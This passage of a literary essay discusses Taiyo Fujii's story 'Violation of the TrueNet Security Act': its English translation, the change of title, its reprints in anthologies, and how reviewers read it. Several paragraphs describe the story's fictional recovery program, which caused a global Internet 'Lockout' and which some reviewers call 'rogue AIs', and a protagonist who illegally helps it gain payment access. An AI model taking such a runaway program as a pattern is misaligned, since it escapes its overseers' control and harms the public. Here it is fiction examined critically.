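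Fujii's comments to VIZ, in an interview about *Orbital Cloud*, fit the story even less well. He criticised "Sorcerer's Apprentice" plots, named after the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. In these plots, he said, a scientist or engineer gains too much power without being careful enough, often because he is too young, too poor or indifferent. Fujii said this doesn't happen in reality, where engineers work hard to solve problems and stop many of them before they become critical.

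Minami closely resembles the figure Fujii objected to. He ignores two warnings, releases a program he doesn't understand and then wonders whether dealing with the consequences is his job. The program is very like the broom because it never stops working on a task, and it has already caused one disaster. The engineers Fujii praised to VIZ are in the story too, but they did their work years earlier, rebuilding the network after the Lockout. Perhaps Fujii didn't see Minami as an apprentice because the story stops before anything goes wrong. He was also speaking about his novels, and may have allowed himself more risk in a short story.

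Much in the text supports a darker reading. Minami tells the story himself, and he makes his decision after two nights without proper sleep, under pressure from a man he has just described as "possessed by dreams of power". He walks to and from work with other people's faces blanked out, and the friends he looks forward to at the end are "not human". Number Five, who is human and tried to stop Minami, is in police custody under Minami's name. Minami could clear him by running after the officers, but he never considers doing it for that reason. After Chen explains the arrest, he doesn't ask what will happen to Number Five.

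SF Encyclopedia finds both "the joys and sorrows of Internet connectivity" in Fujii's work, including the risk that people will cause catastrophes by accident or on purpose. That mixed view fits this ending better than approval or condemnation would. Fujii evidently shares Minami's delight in a program that finally runs, and he closes the story on it. But Minami also sees the danger and puts it aside without an answer, and the story ends before the program has made a valid payment.

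## Publication in English and what readers made of it

Jim Hubbert, a translator who lives in Tokyo, translated the story into English. He also translated Fujii's *Gene Mapper* and Issui Ogawa's novel *The Next Continent*. According to his biography in Lightspeed, he wrote the English subtitles for many of Studio Ghibli's films and advised on the scripts for Japanese-language versions of foreign films, including *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Minami's narration has the short, speech-like sentences that subtitles need.

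### Minami's voice in English

In Hubbert's translation, Minami is slangy, sarcastic and hard on himself. Out of breath after running across a road, he thinks, "Getting old sucks." At work, he yawns until his eyes water, which spoils the office's "cheapshit AR stage". When he sees that somebody is logged in to his server, he wants to "nail this clown".

Number Five talks more like a butler. He tells Minami, "At the risk of seeming impertinent, these revisions do appear meaningless." Japanese can mark this difference with polite verb forms and pronoun choice. English has few equivalents, so Hubbert has to rely on vocabulary. The contrast makes Number Five funny, but it also makes readers likely to tune him out, as Minami does, just when he correctly objects that the connection would be illegal.

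Some of Minami's voice must come from Fujii, who told Lupo that he "enjoyed thinking the way Minami talks". A friend who read three chapters of Fujii's first novel, *Gene Mapper*, told him it was a hard-boiled techno-thriller because it kept strictly to the first person, and Fujii told Gizmodo that this made him see he was writing within a tradition. "Violation" belongs to the same tradition, with a tired man working alone at night in a dark office and making sour remarks about his employer. Only a comparison with the Japanese text would show how much of the slang is Hubbert's own.

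The English text uses some terms inconsistently. Chen's department is Program Design at first and Project Design a few pages later, and Private Mode becomes "Privacy Mode" when the police arrive. The second change could make a reader think the police use a separate system, though nothing else in the scene suggests it.

### The change of title

It isn't publicly known who chose the English title. Hubbert, Fujii and John Joseph Adams, who edits Lightspeed, are the obvious candidates.

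The English title comes from the arrest of Number Five, when an officer cites a warrant "for violation of the TrueNet Security Act", a criminal charge that the police bring against the wrong person.

The new title also changes how the opening reads. Minami says early on that zombies are harmless and nobody needs to track them. Readers of the English version already know that somebody will break the law he is complaining about, so they have a reason to doubt him. By the time he opens the list of payment services at the net café, they can probably see the offence coming before Number Five objects.

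Japanese readers can recognise the original title in Chen's offer at the end. The English version loses this connection, so "collaboration" is just an ordinary word that occurs twice in the last scene.

The Japanese word is borrowed from English and usually means a joint project, often between artists or brands. Translating it literally as "collaboration" would have introduced another sense, helping an enemy who has occupied one's country. That sense would have suited the story, since the recovery program once took the Internet away from everybody by force, but it would have condemned Minami from the start. "Violation" is less damning, because a person can break a law without betraying anyone.

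### From magazine to anthologies

Lightspeed published the story in its July 2015 issue. The contents page, Lightspeed's *July 2015 (Issue 62)*, lists it under "original science fiction", alongside a story by Carrie Vaughn, and lists reprints separately. So the magazine treated the translation as new work, although the Japanese text was two years old. A podcast version came out the same month, according to the bibliographic site Author Wars, which also lists the later printings.

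In 2016 Neil Clarke, the editor of the magazine Clarkesworld, chose the story for his first annual anthology, *The Best Science Fiction of the Year: Volume 1*, from Night Shade Books. The bookseller Seminary Co-op's page, *The Best Science Fiction of the Year*, lists thirty-one stories in the book. According to Adventures Fantastic's review, *The Best Science Fiction of the Year*, Clarke gave the science fiction of 2015 a B- for overall quality in his introduction. The reviewer thought Clarke leaned towards dystopias, and named several favourites from the book but didn't mention Fujii.

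The podcast StarShipSofa released a second audio version on 10 August 2016, in the fourth week of its "Translations Special Month". The episode page, StarShipSofa's *Taiyo Fuji and Jim Hubbert* (2016), lists a running time of an hour and six minutes and credits the audio to Sky Boat Media. Since an outside company made the recording, StarShipSofa may have been rebroadcasting the one from Lightspeed's podcast. The page's heading names Hubbert beside the author, which is a credit translators seldom get, but misspells Fujii as "Fuji".

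StarShipSofa's host, Tony C. Smith, then included the story in *Everyone: Worlds Without Walls*, an anthology with a political purpose. In his appeal for funds, *Support Our Kickstarter*, Smith (2017) described news from Britain and America of division between an "us" and a "them", and of people who wanted to drive others out or wall them off. The book appeared that December with an introduction by Amy H. Sturgis. Big Sky Library's *Everyone* lists Fujii alongside writers such as Samuel R. Delany, Ken Liu and Yukimi Ogawa.

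The theme brings out a side of the story that its reviewers overlooked. Minami calls Chen an "Outsider" and "Chen the Foreign-Born". He says colleagues would normally shun a foreign worker who rose as far as Program Design, and spare Chen only because he is too far ahead of them to be worth dragging down. The plot also depends on getting through two barriers, the moats around Chen's village and the gate of TrueNet. But the story doesn't fit Smith's appeal neatly, because Chen, who has suffered from walls, also has Number Five arrested, and TrueNet's gate exists partly because something dangerous is outside it.

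The next anthology presented the story as a sample of Japanese science fiction. Cristina Jurado chose it for the fifth volume of *The Apex Book of World SF*, a series that Lavie Tidhar began, published in September 2018. Apex Book Company's page, *The Apex Book of World SF*, advertises "Cyberpunk from Spain, Singapore, and Japan". The Japanese cyberpunk must be Fujii's story, since he is the only one of the eighteen authors who is listed under Japan.

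The largest book to reprint the story is Jared Shurin's *The Big Book of Cyberpunk*, which went on sale in the United States on 26 September 2023 with 108 stories. Cyberpunk is the branch of science fiction that grew up in the 1980s around computers, hackers and powerful corporations. The contents list in Black Gate's *Future Treasures* (2023) credits Hubbert and dates the story to 2013, the year of the Japanese original. The publisher split the book into two hardcovers for Britain, as Shurin announced in Raptor Velocity's *The Big Book(s) of Cyberpunk*. Fujii's story is in the second, from 2024, in a section called "Challenge".

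In his introduction to *The Big Book of Cyberpunk, Volume Two*, Shurin (2024) explains that the volume's stories examine how and why people challenge established systems. He doesn't mention Fujii there, but one of his general remarks describes Minami's position well. He writes that many of the characters are starting to see that their system is imperfect, and also that "upending it could lead to something even worse". He adds that human agency is precious and occasionally very dangerous.

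Other parts of Shurin's argument fit the story less well. He thinks readers enjoy cyberpunk because it gives them the "dream of agency", in which flawed and ordinary people can still affect their world. Minami is ordinary, and he changes TrueNet with a short script. But Shurin also describes the genre's underlying theme as "humanity triumphant", with technology influencing human affairs without swallowing them up. At the end of Fujii's story, Minami is delighted to use his agency to help a program towards a place he expects to be "beyond me".

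### The 2015 reviews

The story has had much more attention from editors than from critics. The reviews, interview and encyclopedia discussed here contain roughly a thousand words about it in total, much of that plot summary. None includes a full essay on the story, so any pattern in the responses is based on only a few paragraphs.

Lois Tilton's review in Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, is the longest. She enjoyed the passages of code and the details of reviving obsolete technology, and was surprised to find that her "inner geek must actually live". She couldn't judge whether the quantum network made sense, but said it had enough authenticity to fool her if it didn't. She found it "rather heartwarming" that Anonymous was still active, mask included, and concluded that Minami had the soul of a hacker after all. She didn't mark the story "recommended", though she gave that mark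 to some others in the column. Later in the column, reviewing a Norman Spinrad story about hackers, Tilton suggested comparing the two on "the impossibility of actually taking down the Internet, whole and entire". This is the only doubt any reviewer raised about the Lockout itself.

Chuck Rothman, in the review magazine Tangent, called the story "cyberpunkish" three years before Apex advertised it as cyberpunk. He described it as a well-told "Super Hacker story" and a worthwhile read, though he found the concept somewhat familiar. He also thought the story mainly revealed a situation, but allowed that it did more than that because the events affect Minami's life. His point about structure is a good one, since much of the story consists of Minami finding out what has already happened, from the log, the network address and finally Chen. But "Super Hacker" is a poor description of Minami, who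 can't read the cleverest code in his own program.

Learned Foote recommended the story in Black Gate's *Short Speculative Fiction*, a round-up of three magazines for July 2015, and it was his only choice from Lightspeed. He liked the trick of opening with zombies that turn out to be computer programs. He noted that the story takes great pleasure in PHP and keyboards, "but somehow still manages to be a thrilling ride". His "somehow" assumes that so much code ought to have put readers off. (Anyone searching for the review should know that the page prints the title as "Trunet" and the author as "Fuji".)

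Tilton, Foote and Rothman all concentrated on programs, obsolete skills and hacking. Tilton mentioned TrueNet's strict security and the law that keeps Minami in his job, but only to explain the premise. Foote wrote that people built the new network to protect themselves from a berserk Internet, which is close to how the network's defenders would describe it. None of them mentioned the system that watches Minami's eyes, the police key to Private Mode or the arrest. They also didn't discuss what might happen if the recovery program learned to spend money, although Rothman's remark that Minami's discovery "opens up some strange possibilities" may allude to this. The English title names the crime, but it seems to have had no influence on them.

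The reviewers may have noticed these things without mentioning them. Short reviews often avoid giving away an ending, and the arrest and Chen's plan both come in the last scene. This explains Rothman's and Foote's omissions well enough, but Tilton's less well, because she gave away other endings in her column, such as the couple getting back together in Maggie Clark's "Live from the Air Chair." The watching of Minami's eyes comes in the first scene, so the reviewers could have mentioned it without spoiling anything.

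Robyn Lupo, who interviewed Fujii for Lightspeed, discussed the ending that summer and used the phrase "brilliant renewal" for both Minami and his society. The phrase is easy to defend for Minami, who begins the story bored and ends it happy, even though he is about to become a wanted man. It is harder to defend for society, because by the last page the only change to the network or the city is that a broken payment service has connected to TrueNet. Lupo must have been relying on Chen's prediction of what will happen next.

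### Later readers

The reviewer in Skiffy and Fanty's *Book Review* (October 2018), which covers the Apex anthology, responded to the story much as the 2015 reviewers had. The reviewer called it a "special treat" for "code monkeys", whose skills Minami shares. The reviewer found that it became technical very fast and suspected that programmers would appreciate it more, "but I loved it anyway". The review says Minami is called upon to rescue his orphaned creation, but he finds SocialPay himself and decides to look at it before anyone asks him to. The word "rescue" also leaves out the law he breaks in the process.

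Skiffy and Fanty also blamed the Lockout on "rogue AIs". Tilton had earlier blamed a malfunctioning recovery program, and Rothman and Foote had both blamed the Internet itself. Fujii leaves the cause open, but reviewers readily settle on one. The cause a reader assumes affects how they understand the ending, because helping a program that once malfunctioned is a different sort of risk from helping one that rebelled.

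Rachel Cordasco, who specialises in science fiction in translation, came closest to a political reading in her review of the Apex volume for Strange Horizons in March 2019. She had found Fujii's story fun, fast-paced and gripping when it first appeared. Having since read *Gene Mapper* and *Orbital Cloud*, she now admired how Fujii worked discussions of code into a larger story about a world after the Internet. She called it part detective story and part thought experiment, one that makes readers consider what might come after today's global network. She wrote that the Internet they know is "as much about power and freedom as it is about code and calculations". She also published a version of the review on her own site, SF in Translation, as *The Apex Book of World SF 5, edited by Cristina Jurado*, and the two should count as one opinion.

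Cordasco's account suggests that she changed her mind because she reread the story after reading two of Fujii's novels, not because the world had changed. A magazine reviewer working through a month's fiction usually reads a story once. Even so, she gave power and freedom only half a sentence, which was about today's Internet. She didn't say who holds power over TrueNet, or whether Minami is right to trust Chen with it.

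Reviewing Jared Shurin's anthology *The Big Book of Cyberpunk* for Locus, Kincaid (2023) argued that cyberpunk began as a distinctly American form and failed to spread effectively to other English-speaking countries. He argued that it was taken up in other languages after it had apparently died in the United States, and gave "Violation" as his example. In context this is a compliment, because he doubted that up to three-quarters of the book was cyberpunk at all. He objected that Shurin's definition, "literature about change", would include nearly all science fiction.

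Kincaid said nothing more about Fujii, although two of his general observations about cyberpunk would apply to the story. He joked that characters in cyberpunk can't take anything in unless they see it through a lens, and Minami sees Tokyo through contact lenses that blank most of it out. He also noticed that in later stories an algorithm tends to fill the role that corporations had in early cyberpunk, and gave two examples in which something called The Machine rules. Fujii's recovery program does not yet rule anyone, but Chen wants to give it money and computing power, which would be a step toward that role.

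The most recent substantial comment is in the SF Encyclopedia entry, last updated on 2 June 2025. It compares Fujii's cynical use of cyberpunk with the work of Neal Stephenson and the Chinese writer Ma Boyong. Its only sentence on this story is the remark about AR lenses and advertising. No earlier reviewer had singled out the lenses, but the entry treats them as a defence against distraction rather than surveillance. It discusses police surveillance mainly in connection with another of Fujii's books, *Big Data Connect*.
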